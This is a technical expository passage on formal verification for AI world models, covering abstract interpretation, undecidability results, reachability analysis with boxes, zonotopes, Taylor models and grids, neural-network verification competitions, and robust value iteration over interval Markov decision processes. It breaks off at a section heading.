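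Probabilities complicate the formula. Suppose that rises of 1 and 2 are equally likely. The tank then leaves the low group with probability 0 from level 0, ½ from level 3 and 1 from level 4, so g can't give a single probability distribution for the whole group that is right for all three levels. The model has to return something less specific, such as a set of distributions. The world model in the 2024 paper's appendix does this.

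### Abstract interpretation

An engineer who has chosen a set of abstract states still needs a way to calculate with them. Patrick and Radhia Cousot provided one in 1977, called *abstract interpretation*. They developed it for programs, but Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* describes it as a theory that applies to any system that changes in separate steps (a discrete dynamic system).

The method uses two maps. The *abstraction* map α summarises a set of real states. The *concretisation* map γ returns all the real states a summary could stand for. Suppose the summaries are ranges of levels. Then α({0, 2, 5}) is the range [0, 5], and γ([0, 5]) is the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which keeps all the original states and adds 1, 3 and 4.

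One condition links the maps. For every set of real states S and every summary r,

α(S) ⊑ r if and only if S ⊆ γ(r)

where ⊑ means "is at least as precise as". For ranges, it means "lies inside". Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection. If r is α(S) itself, the left side is true, so S ⊆ γ(α(S)), which means that summarising never drops a real state. The condition also makes α(S) the most precise summary that covers S, because any other summary r that covers S must satisfy α(S) ⊑ r.

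The two maps determine the *best abstract step*. Let F(S) be the set of levels that the tank can reach in one step from a level in S. To take this abstract step from a summary r, the analyser lists the real states that r stands for, applies the real rules to each, and summarises the results. The result is α(F(γ(r))). Any step that returns a less precise summary is also sound, and it may take much less computation.

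With the three groups as summaries, "high" stands for levels 5, 6 and 7. The rules take these to 2, 3 and 8, which are summarised as "low or overflow". Even the best abstract step produces the false alarm, because no summary built from these groups can describe levels 5 and 6 without including 7.

Ranges can, and they are enough to prove the tank safe. The analyser starts with the range [0, 0]. In each round it takes the best abstract step and extends the range to include the result:

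- From level 0 the water can reach 1 or 2, so the range becomes [0, 2].
- From 0 to 2 it can reach 4, so the range becomes [0, 4].
- From 0 to 4 it can reach 6, so the range becomes [0, 6].
- From 0 to 6 it can reach only levels between 1 and 6, so the range stays at [0, 6].

The final range contains the starting level and every level that can follow from a level inside it. By the same induction as before, the water level never leaves this range, and the tank never overflows. Ranges are the simplest of several kinds of numerical summary, but they can include values the system can't take. If a system can be only at 3 or 9, for example, the range also includes 5.

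### Widening

The calculation had to end because a range of nine levels can grow only a few times. A program variable may have no such limit. If a loop keeps adding 1 to a counter, its range grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1], then [0, 2], and so on, and the analyser never finishes.

The Cousots' solution is *widening*. When a bound moves from one round to the next, the analyser replaces it with the most extreme value possible, since it may keep moving. For the counter, the range jumps to [0, ∞). The next round adds nothing, so the analysis ends. A widening rule must produce a range that includes both the old range and whatever the last step added, so that the result stays sound. It must also make every sequence of widened ranges stop growing after finitely many rounds, so that the analysis always ends.

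The guess can make the range much less precise. In the tank's first round, the upper bound moves from 0 to 2, so an analyser that widens immediately raises it to 8. The range then includes level 7 and the overflow, which brings back the false alarm. If the analyser had waited three rounds, the range would have settled at [0, 6] without widening, but no fixed waiting time suits every loop.

Analysers can sometimes recover the lost precision by taking further steps from the widened range and keeping only the values those steps still produce. Suppose the loop stops when the counter reaches a million. Widening gives [0, ∞), but the loop adds 1 only to values below a million, so another step lowers the upper bound to a million. This doesn't work for the tank, because the range [0, 8] includes 7 and the rules take 7 to 8. Another step therefore keeps 8 in the range, and the apparent overflow remains.

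### Rice's theorem

Even a clever analyser cannot remove all such false alarms. Cousot explains in *Abstract Interpretation Based Formal Methods and Future Challenges* that some approximation is unavoidable because program correctness is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it is correct.

The general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can always finish and correctly decide whether a given program has such a property. The theorem covers "this program returns 0 for every input", for example, but not "this program has 200 lines", which describes the program's text.

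No algorithm can correctly check a safety property such as "this program never opens the valve" for every program. If a checker could do this, then for any program P that has no code for opening the valve, we could write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, because one could otherwise write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the algorithm's answer.

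No automatic method for checking general programs can always terminate, miss no violations and raise no false alarms. Testers and bug finders accept missed violations. A search through all possible proofs may run forever if no proof exists. Conservative overapproximation allows false alarms so that it can always terminate and miss no violations.

*Abstract Interpretation*, a page from the École normale supérieure in Paris, states that complete tools, which raise no false alarms, are "impossible to design, by undecidability". This is true of tools that also terminate and miss no errors. A tool that approves every program raises no false alarms, but it misses every error.

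Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so a verifier could eventually check them all. But one kilobyte of memory can hold 2⁸¹⁹² different contents, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so checking every state is impractical for most software.

### Systems that mix switching and continuous change

World models often have to describe physical quantities that change continuously while a controller switches things on and off. A *hybrid automaton* represents both, using a finite number of modes, such as "valve open" and "valve closed", and real-valued variables that change by a different rule in each mode. For a safety proof, the main question is *reachability*, or whether the system can ever get from a starting state to a given set of bad states.

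In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) tried to determine which hybrid automata allow an algorithm that can always answer this question. In the simplest kind, the timed automaton, every variable is a clock that runs at the same constant speed. Earlier researchers had shown that reachability is decidable for timed automata, but undecidable if they also have three stopwatches, which are clocks that can pause. The 1998 journal version proves that a single stopwatch is enough to make it undecidable.

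The proof turns the question of whether a program ever finishes into one about reachability. A machine with two counters and a few simple instructions can compute anything an ordinary computer can, and a hybrid automaton with one stopwatch can simulate such a machine. A continuous variable can hold a counter of any size because an exact real number has room for unlimited digits. An algorithm that decided reachability for these automata would therefore decide whether any given program finishes.

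Henzinger and colleagues also found a useful class on the decidable side. In a *rectangular automaton*, each variable changes at any rate within fixed limits. One of their examples is a tank in which the water falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 in the other. Reachability is decidable for these automata under two restrictions:

- The automaton never compares two variables that have different rate limits.
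- Whenever a variable's rate limits change, the variable gets a new value from a fixed range.

The algorithm translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 variables. Its memory use grows only polynomially with the size of the automaton, but its running time can grow exponentially. Dropping either restriction makes reachability undecidable.

The second restriction is hard to meet in physical systems. When a valve turns in an ordinary water tank, the water switches from falling to rising, but its level doesn't jump, so the tank doesn't qualify. Overapproximation can sometimes get around this. Suppose the valve turns only when the level is between 99 and 101 centimetres. The engineer can let the modelled level change to any value in that range at the moment of switching. The true level is one of the options, so the model keeps coverage, and the automaton now meets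 the restriction. However, the modelled level can jump by up to 2 centimetres at every switch, which could produce a false alarm if the safety limit is close.

### What remains possible for restricted models

These results concern single methods that must work for every member of some large classes. They don't prevent anyone from proving a particular system safe. A verifier can settle any safety question about the nine-level tank by visiting each level. ENS reports that industry uses analysers with very few or no false alarms for specific families of programs and properties. The analysers' designers could choose summaries to suit the calculations those programs perform.

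Once models include probabilities, no algorithm can always decide, even for finite models, whether every behaviour is at most as likely in one model as in another. But Urabe and Hasuo show that a simulation between the two models, if it exists, is a solution to a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve. If the software finds a solution, every behaviour is at most as likely in the first model as in the second. This may still be true when the software finds no solution, as Urabe and Hasuo show with an example of two models that have exactly the same probabilities but no forward or backward simulation between them.

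Step-by-step proofs are more powerful than this suggests when no probabilities are involved. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that if a model covers all of a system's finite histories, a two-stage proof of that coverage always exists, with a forward simulation into some intermediate model and a backward simulation from there. The proof may be hard to find, because the intermediate model may be infinite.

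A verifier for an AI system also has an easier task than the perfect checker that Rice's theorem rules out, because it doesn't have to classify every plan correctly. It can reject any plan that it fails to prove safe within, say, an hour. The AI can then propose others, and only one useful plan has to pass. How often one will pass depends on how precise the model is and on whether the AI can choose plans that are easy to verify, so undecidability alone doesn't determine it.

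## Following all possible states forward in time

The storage tank's state is one whole number, so a range was enough to describe the possible water levels. Most world models have several continuous quantities that affect one another, such as a car's position, speed and heading. *Reachability analysis* extends the method to these systems. For each moment, the analyser calculates a region that contains every state the system could be in, then checks that the region contains no unsafe states.

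### The basic loop

Suppose a delivery robot is rolling towards a wall. The wall is 3 metres past a marked line. The robot starts up to 0.2 metres past the line, at a speed between 1 and 1.2 metres a second. Every second it moves forward by its current speed and then brakes to half that speed, while bumps in the floor add or remove up to 0.1 metres a second. If p is the position, v the speed and w the effect of the bumps, the rules are

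p′ = p + v

v′ = v/2 + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

The safety specification is that p stays below 3. The analyser repeats five steps:

1. Take the set of states the robot could be in now.
2. Apply the rules to the whole set, ignoring the bumps.
3. Enclose the result in a shape that the computer can store.
4. Enlarge the shape to allow for every possible bump.
5. Check whether the shape overlaps with the wall. If it doesn't, start again from this shape.

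The simplest shape is a *box*, which has a separate range for each variable. With boxes, the loop gives these results:

| Seconds | Position (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.4 to 2.1 | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.5 to 2.55 | −0.05 to 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.45 to 2.88 | −0.13 to 0.26 |
| 5 | 1.33 to 3.14 | −0.16 to 0.23 |

The robot is safe for four seconds, but the fifth box extends past the wall. A robot that starts at 0.2 metres with a speed of 1.2 and gets the largest push every second would reach the wall, so this isn't a false alarm.

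The boxes also contain impossible states. After one second, the robot can be at exactly 1 metre only if it started at the line with a speed of 1, so its new speed can't be above 0.6, but the box allows 0.7. These impossible states don't affect the highest position here, but in other systems they accumulate, because each round starts from the shape that the last one produced.

As with the storage tank, the guarantee holds for any horizon if a new shape ever fits inside an earlier one. Otherwise, it holds only up to the last point in time the analyser has computed.

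Physical systems also move between time steps. A pendulum could hit something and swing back between two checks, so tools for continuous systems enclose all the states in each time interval. This loses some precision. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), on a competition for reachability tools, describes a small vehicle that reaches its target only at the last moment, after 10 seconds. The tool JuliaReach gets a tighter result by evaluating its formula at exactly 10 seconds than by using the whole last interval.

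### Forgotten dependencies

Let x be any number between 0 and 1. Then x − x is 0, but *interval arithmetic*, which calculates only with ranges, gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1] because the ranges don't record that both terms are the same number. Researchers call this the *dependency problem*.

Overapproximation can make a good controller look dangerous. Suppose the analyser calculates the robot's braking separately and then subtracts it from the speed. If the speed is between 1 and 1.2 metres a second, the braking is between 0.5 and 0.6, so the analyser calculates a new speed between 0.4 and 0.7. The true range is 0.5 to 0.6, because a faster robot also brakes harder. Even without bumps, the calculated range becomes 1.5 times as wide every second, while the true range halves. After ten seconds, the calculated range is 11.5 metres a second wide, and the true range is 0.0002 wide.

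Sometimes rewriting the formula solves the problem. For x − x², interval arithmetic again gives [−1, 1], although the true range is [0, ¼]. The equivalent formula ¼ − (x − ½)² contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, ¼].

Another remedy is to cut the starting range into pieces and analyse each one separately. With n equal pieces, the result for x − x shrinks to [−1/n, 1/n]. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables, so cutting the range of each of six variables into ten produces a million pieces.

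### Wrapping

Precision also falls when the true set doesn't fit the shape that encloses it. This error can grow with every step, which is called the *wrapping effect*. For example, suppose a system turns a square one unit wide by 45 degrees around its centre at every step. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 units wide. The next step turns this larger box, which then needs an even larger box around it. After 8 steps the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 units wide, although the true square has made a full turn and is back where it started.

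Smaller steps don't help. Turning a square by a small angle θ makes the box that encloses it cos θ + sin θ times as wide. After a full circle in 360 one-degree steps, the box is about 480 times as wide as it was at the start, and this factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink. The effect is common because anything that swings or vibrates traces circles or ellipses when its speed is plotted against its position.

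A *zonotope* avoids the wrapping effect if the system is linear. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and it contains every point of the form

c + a₁g₁ + … + aₚgₚ, with each a between −1 and 1

The square, for example, has its centre at (0, 0) and the generators (½, 0) and (0, ½). The computer turns the square by turning its centre and each generator. This is exact apart from rounding, so after 8 turns the zonotope is the original square again.

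The coefficients also record dependencies. If x = ½ + ½a, then x − x is 0 because the terms with a cancel. Computing x − x² produces a², which isn't linear, so the computer can replace it with ½ + ½b, where b is a new coefficient between −1 and 1. Then x² becomes ⅜ + ½a + ⅛b, and x − x² becomes ⅛ − ⅛b, which lies between 0 and ¼. This range is exact, but each replacement of this kind generally adds some error.

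Checking whether a zonotope crosses a flat boundary also takes little computation. If h is a vector perpendicular to the boundary, the largest value of h·x in the zonotope is h·c + |h·g₁| + … + |h·gₚ|.

The main drawback is that the list of generators grows. Three independent disturbances add 3,000 generators over 1,000 steps. Tools usually shorten the list by replacing the smallest generators with a box, which brings back a little wrapping.

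### Polyhedra, Taylor models and grids

A zonotope is always symmetrical about its centre, so it can't represent a triangle, and the overlap of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope. This causes difficulty when a controller switches modes at a boundary, because the analyser then needs only the part of the set on one side, and that part may not be a zonotope.

*Polyhedra* can represent any convex region with flat faces. The computer stores each polyhedron as a list of linear inequalities and finds the overlap of two by joining their lists. Other operations take much more computation. Adding disturbances can multiply the number of faces, and some algorithms need a list of corners. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces but about a million corners.

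A *Taylor model* can represent curved sets. It describes each variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a range for the remaining error. Keeping the starting state in the polynomial preserves dependencies over many steps. But a polynomial of degree k in n variables can have (n + k)!/(n! k!) coefficients. With 12 variables, that is up to 13 coefficients for degree 1, 455 for degree 3 and 6,188 for degree 5. In the settings that Sasaki and colleagues list for JuliaReach, the polynomials have degree 3 or 5 in time but only degree 1 in the starting state.

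*Hamilton–Jacobi* methods use a grid of points instead of a shape, and usually work backwards from the end of the horizon. At each point they calculate a safety margin V. Let ℓ(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe region, counted as negative inside it. At the end of the horizon V equals ℓ, and for each earlier step k,

Vₖ(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u min_d Vₖ₊₁(f(x, u, d)) }

where f gives the next state, u is the controller's choice and d is the disturbance. The controller picks the best option it has, and the disturbance then does as much harm as possible. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system safe from that state. In continuous time, the formula becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

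The resulting safe region can have any shape, including holes and separate pieces, and the calculation also finds the controller's best choices. However, a grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables, 10¹² for six and 10²⁴ for twelve. Values of V between grid points are estimates, so a rigorous proof also needs a bound on the error.

| Representation | What it represents exactly | Numbers stored for n variables | Effect of more steps |
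|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Independent ranges | 2n | Same storage, but wrapping can grow exponentially |
| Zonotope with p generators | Boxes after a linear map | n(p + 1) | More generators with every disturbance |
| Polyhedron with m faces | Convex regions with flat faces | m(n + 1) | m can grow exponentially |
| Taylor model of degree k | Boxes after a polynomial map | Up to n(n + k)!/(n! k!), plus n error ranges | Same storage, but the error ranges can grow |
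| Grid with N points per variable | Nothing between the grid points | Nⁿ | Same storage, but grid errors can add up |

### Chaos and the horizon

Better shapes reduce only the error that the analysis adds. In a *chaotic* system, the true set of states also grows quickly, because small differences at the start become large ones. An initial error δ grows roughly to δe^(λt) after time t, where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If predictions are useful until the error reaches Δ, the useful horizon is about

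T = ln(Δ/δ) / λ

Halving δ therefore extends the horizon by only ln 2 / λ, however small δ already is. Suppose λ is 0.5 per second and an error of 1 metre is too much. If engineers can measure the starting position to within a millimetre, they can predict about 13.8 seconds ahead. Measuring to half a millimetre extends this to 15.2 seconds. Measuring to a micrometre, a thousand times more precisely than to a millimetre, would only double the original horizon to 27.6 seconds.

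This limits forecasts, but some safety proofs don't depend on them. Lorenz's 1963 model of convection is the standard example of chaos, yet its states all end up in a bounded region and never leave it. An analyser can prove this without predicting where in the region the system will be. The proof for the heated tank didn't depend on a forecast either.

A controller can also remove the growth. The delivery robot halves any difference in speed every second, so its starting speed soon stops mattering. When a system's controller keeps correcting errors, a specification such as "stay in this region" is therefore much easier to verify over a long horizon than one that depends on exactly where the system will be.

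### Neural networks in the loop

If the controller is a neural network, the analyser also has to pass the set of states through the network every time the controller acts. Each layer of a typical network calculates weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function to each sum. The most common is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0.

The weighted sums are linear, so zonotopes can represent them exactly. The ReLU function is linear on either side of 0 but has a kink at 0. The kink is a problem only for neurons whose input could be either positive or negative.

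Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two neurons that both calculate max(0, x). The network subtracts one from the other, so its output is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range [0, 1] and the output the range [−1, 1].

Linear bounds are better because they refer back to x. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

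In the example, the upper bound is (x + 1)/2. With α = ½, the lower bound is x/2, so the difference between the neurons is at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½. By symmetry it is at least −½. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic. A method called CROWN passes such bounds through every layer of a network, and its successor α-CROWN also searches for the best values of α.

Finding the exact answer requires considering two cases separately. If x is positive, both neurons output x, and otherwise both output 0, so the difference is always 0. But a network with k neurons of this kind can have up to 2ᵏ cases. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, has 300 neurons per network, so each network can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

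Guy Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed how to turn a well-known logic problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The problem is to make each of a set of variables true or false so that every clause, such as "A or not B or C", is true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − max(0, 1 − (A + (1 − B) + C))

is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network can calculate this for every clause and add up the results. With some extra neurons to rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the sum can reach the number of clauses only if the logic problem has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network can reach a given output could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

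Faster methods replace each ReLU with a convex region that contains it. In the example, the tightest such region for one neuron is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Even this triangle allows a difference of ½, because at x = 0 one neuron could output ½ and the other 0. In 2019, Hadi Salman and co-authors tested how much this limitation matters for image classifiers. They used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to calculate the best bounds that such methods can give. These bounds were not much better than those from existing fast methods, and a wide gap remained between the image changes that the methods could prove harmless and those that attackers could exploit. They called this a "convex relaxation barrier".

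The barrier applies to methods that relax each neuron separately. Modern tools avoid it by considering several neurons together or by using *branch and bound*. A branch-and-bound tool first tries linear bounds. If they are too loose, it splits the problem in two and repeats the process on each half. For example, it may assume that one neuron's input is positive in one half and negative in the other. It can often finish after checking far fewer than 2ᵏ cases.

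### Verifying networks on their own

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, tests how well these methods work. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Most properties concern small changes to the input, such as whether slightly altering an image can change how the network classifies it. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

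In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the main track, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The following year, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how uneven this success was:

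| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs (images) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
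| Vision transformers (images) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The overall figure of 94% falls to 91% without safeNLP, whose tiny networks account for almost a third of the problems. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real-world properties a tool could settle, because the organisers of some benchmarks removed problems that were too easy.

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the problems for vision transformers, which have fewer than 80,000 parameters but use more complicated functions than ReLU.

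Four tools solved all 100 problems in a benchmark of 3-SAT problems encoded as network verification problems, with up to 100 variables each. This does not contradict the NP-completeness theorem, which concerns the worst case as networks grow, because these networks had at most 35,000 parameters.

A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits a problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but proved only 544 properties. Some of the difference may be due to hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

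Vibecheck, the runner-up, settled 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that AI can already reduce the work that verification takes, but it also makes checking the verifiers themselves more important.

The competition can only partly do this. If a tool finds a counterexample, the organisers can run the network and see whether the property fails. If a tool reports a proof, they accept it unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT had 10 incorrect results on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark leaves out nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty verifier could easily go unnoticed there. Ladner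 and colleagues' long-term goals include having tools output proofs that others can check.

A further problem is that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round to a limited number of digits. For inputs very close to the boundary of a property, whether the property holds can depend on the software that runs the network. A proof about the ideal network may therefore not fully apply to the real one unless the verifier allows for rounding errors.

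### Verifying networks that control something

VNN-COMP tests tools on networks alone. The 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe is closer to what a world model requires, because each network controls a physical system. It tested four tools on 12 benchmarks, including a car that must keep its distance, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The same workshop also tests tools on systems without neural networks. One *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers two tools on eight problems with linear dynamics, and another (2026) covers six tools on seven problems with nonlinear dynamics.

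The neural controllers are much smaller than the networks in VNN-COMP, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, making 23 cases in all. In 21 of them, at least one tool proved the specification or found a violation. The set of settled cases is almost the same as the year before.

The two open cases are the docking spacecraft and a cart that balances a pole. For the spacecraft, simulations look stable, but the set the tool CORA calculates "explodes over time". JuliaReach can prove safety only if the range of starting speeds in each direction is halved. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so the analyser must pass the set through the network 500 times, and small losses of precision add up. CORA succeeds if each starting range is reduced to 40% of its width.

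The choice of shape can greatly affect how long a proof takes and how large a starting set it can cover. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which have uncertain starting values. CORA, which uses a curved kind of zonotope, proved it safe in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines Taylor models with linear bounds for the network, cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took nearly an hour. JuliaReach, which combines Taylor models with zonotopes, succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. Covering the original set at that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, pieces.

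Training can also make a controller easier to verify. One benchmark has two controllers for a robot that must avoid an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Eight of the 23 cases concern an aircraft whose pilot follows a network's advice to avoid another plane. The pilot can choose between several accelerations, and the specification requires safety for every choice. To make the problem manageable, the tools assume either that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or that the pilot always picks the one that brings the planes closer together. If the aircraft starts by descending at 22.5 feet a second, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove it safe with the first kind of pilot and find a violation with the second. Someone who checked only the first kind would have approved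 an unsafe system. Checking only the worst acceleration at each moment could also miss a dangerous sequence of choices.

The result can also depend on details of the model, such as how often the controller updates its command. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification if it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse controllers that react continuously, and it found that the same network violates the specification when it reacts continuously.

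If an AI proposed a plan in advance instead of controlling the physical system directly, a verifier wouldn't have to analyse the AI's network. It would only have to analyse how the physical system responds to a fixed list of commands, however large the AI is. But a fixed plan can't correct errors. If the delivery robot followed a fixed braking schedule, the bumps would widen the range of its possible speeds by 0.2 m/s every second, to 2.2 m/s after ten seconds. If the robot instead halved its actual speed every second, the range would never be wider than 0.4 m/s. An AI could combine the advantages of both approaches by proposing a plan together with a simple correction rule. If the rule and the physical system are both linear, a verifier can analyse them exactly with zonotopes.

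## Bounding the probability of harm when the odds are uncertain

Reachability analysis shows whether harm is possible, but for many systems harm is always possible. The delivery robot was safe for four seconds because no bump could change its speed by more than 0.1 metres a second. If the sizes of the bumps follow a bell curve instead, a bump of any size is possible, so the reachable set soon includes the wall, whatever the controller does. A verifier can still check whether the probability of a collision stays below the tolerance.

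### Why a single distribution is a strong claim

To calculate the probability of harm from one distribution, an engineer has to give exact odds for everything that could happen. Evidence rarely singles out one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of how strongly someone should believe that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. It would be hard to justify answering 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Small errors in the odds can also multiply. If harm requires three independent failures, and each has a probability of 0.002 rather than the 0.001 in the model, the real probability of harm is eight times the calculated one.

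Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* develops a general theory of probability claims that are weaker than a single distribution. The engineer keeps every distribution that is consistent with the evidence, and these form the credal set. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. A safety proof requires the upper probability of harm, which equals 1 minus the lower probability of staying safe.

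Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn puzzle shows the difference. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution justifies both choices, because preferring red requires red to be more likely than blue, and preferring "not red" requires the opposite. The credal set gives red a probability of ⅓ and blue anything from 0 to ⅔. In the worst case, a bet on red wins with probability ⅓ and a bet on blue with probability 0. The worst-case probability is ⅔ for "not red" and ⅓ for "not blue", so someone who compares worst cases would make both choices.

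The world models of Dalrymple and colleagues combine probability with nondeterminism, and credal sets include both as extreme cases. A credal set with a single distribution represents ordinary probability, and one with all possible distributions represents pure nondeterminism.

### From grouped states to ranges

The *Markov decision process* is the standard model of actions with random results. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state. If an engineer groups the states, these probabilities become ranges.

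If the water level in the storage tank is equally likely to rise by 1 or 2, and levels 3 and 4 are grouped together, the water leaves the group with probability ½ from level 3 and 1 from level 4. The model therefore gives a range of [½, 1] for leaving and [0, ½] for staying. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also sets its ranges using the lowest and highest probabilities in each group.

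The result is an *interval Markov decision process*. A distribution is feasible if each probability lies within its range and the probabilities add up to 1. The model has coverage if the ranges contain the true probabilities for every real state in the group.

The model also has to let the probabilities change from one step to the next, even if the rules of the real system never change. The water could be at level 3 on one visit to the group and level 4 on the next. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the environment choose a new feasible distribution after every action.

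Probability ranges for individual regions can still lose information. In an example from *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), the system has at least a 1 in 5 chance of landing in one of two neighbouring regions. But its chance of landing in a given one of them could be 0, so the lower bound for each is 0, and the interval model allows behaviour in which the system has no chance of reaching either. The paper removes some of these false behaviours by adding ranges for clusters of regions.

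### Robust value iteration

To find the highest probability of harm, a verifier can work backwards from the end of the horizon. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps, starting from state s. V₀ is 1 for harmful states and 0 for all others. Harmful states keep the value 1, and for every other state

Vₖ(s) = min_a max_p Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

where a is the controller's action, p is any feasible distribution for that state and action, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. This is *robust value iteration*.

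Suppose a moving robot will collide, skid or park in the next second, with these ranges:

| Next state | Harm value | Probability range |
|---|---|---|
| Collided | 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Skidding | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Parked | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

Skidding has a harm value of 0.2 because a skidding robot collides with probability 0.2 and otherwise parks. A parked robot stays parked. The verifier finds the worst feasible distribution as follows:

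1. Give each next state its lower bound. These add up to 0.71, so a probability of 0.29 is still free.
2. Start with the most harmful state and raise "collided" to its upper bound of 0.05. This uses 0.04 and leaves 0.25.
3. Raise "skidding" to its upper bound of 0.3. This uses 0.2 and leaves 0.05.
4. Give the remaining 0.05 to "parked", which ends up with 0.65.

The highest probability of harm is 0.05 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.65 × 0 = 0.11. No other allowed distribution gives a higher value, because this one already puts as much probability as possible on the more harmful states. To find the lowest probability of harm, the verifier assigns the free 0.29 starting with the least harmful state. All of it fits in "parked", which rises to 0.89, and the result is 0.01 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03. The true probability is therefore between 0.03 and 0.11. The proof succeeds if the tolerance is 0.12 but fails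 if it is 0.05, even though the true probability may be below 0.05.

The full calculation takes two rounds to settle:

| Steps left | Collided | Skidding | Parked | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.11 |

If the robot has several possible actions, the verifier repeats the update for each and keeps the one with the lowest upper bound on the probability of harm. It therefore selects an action with a harm probability between 0.03 and 0.11 over one with a harm probability between 0.01 and 0.15.

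When the guarantee has no time limit, programs usually repeat the rounds until the values almost stop changing. This can be unsafe because the values rise from 0, so stopping early gives a figure that is too low. Suppose a machine runs forever and fails with probability one in two million at each step. It will almost certainly fail eventually. But a program that stops when the values change by less than one in a million will stop after the first round and report a harm probability of 0.0000005. A safety proof needs a second calculation that approaches the answer from above. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tracks both a lower and an upper bound.

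### Rectangularity and its price

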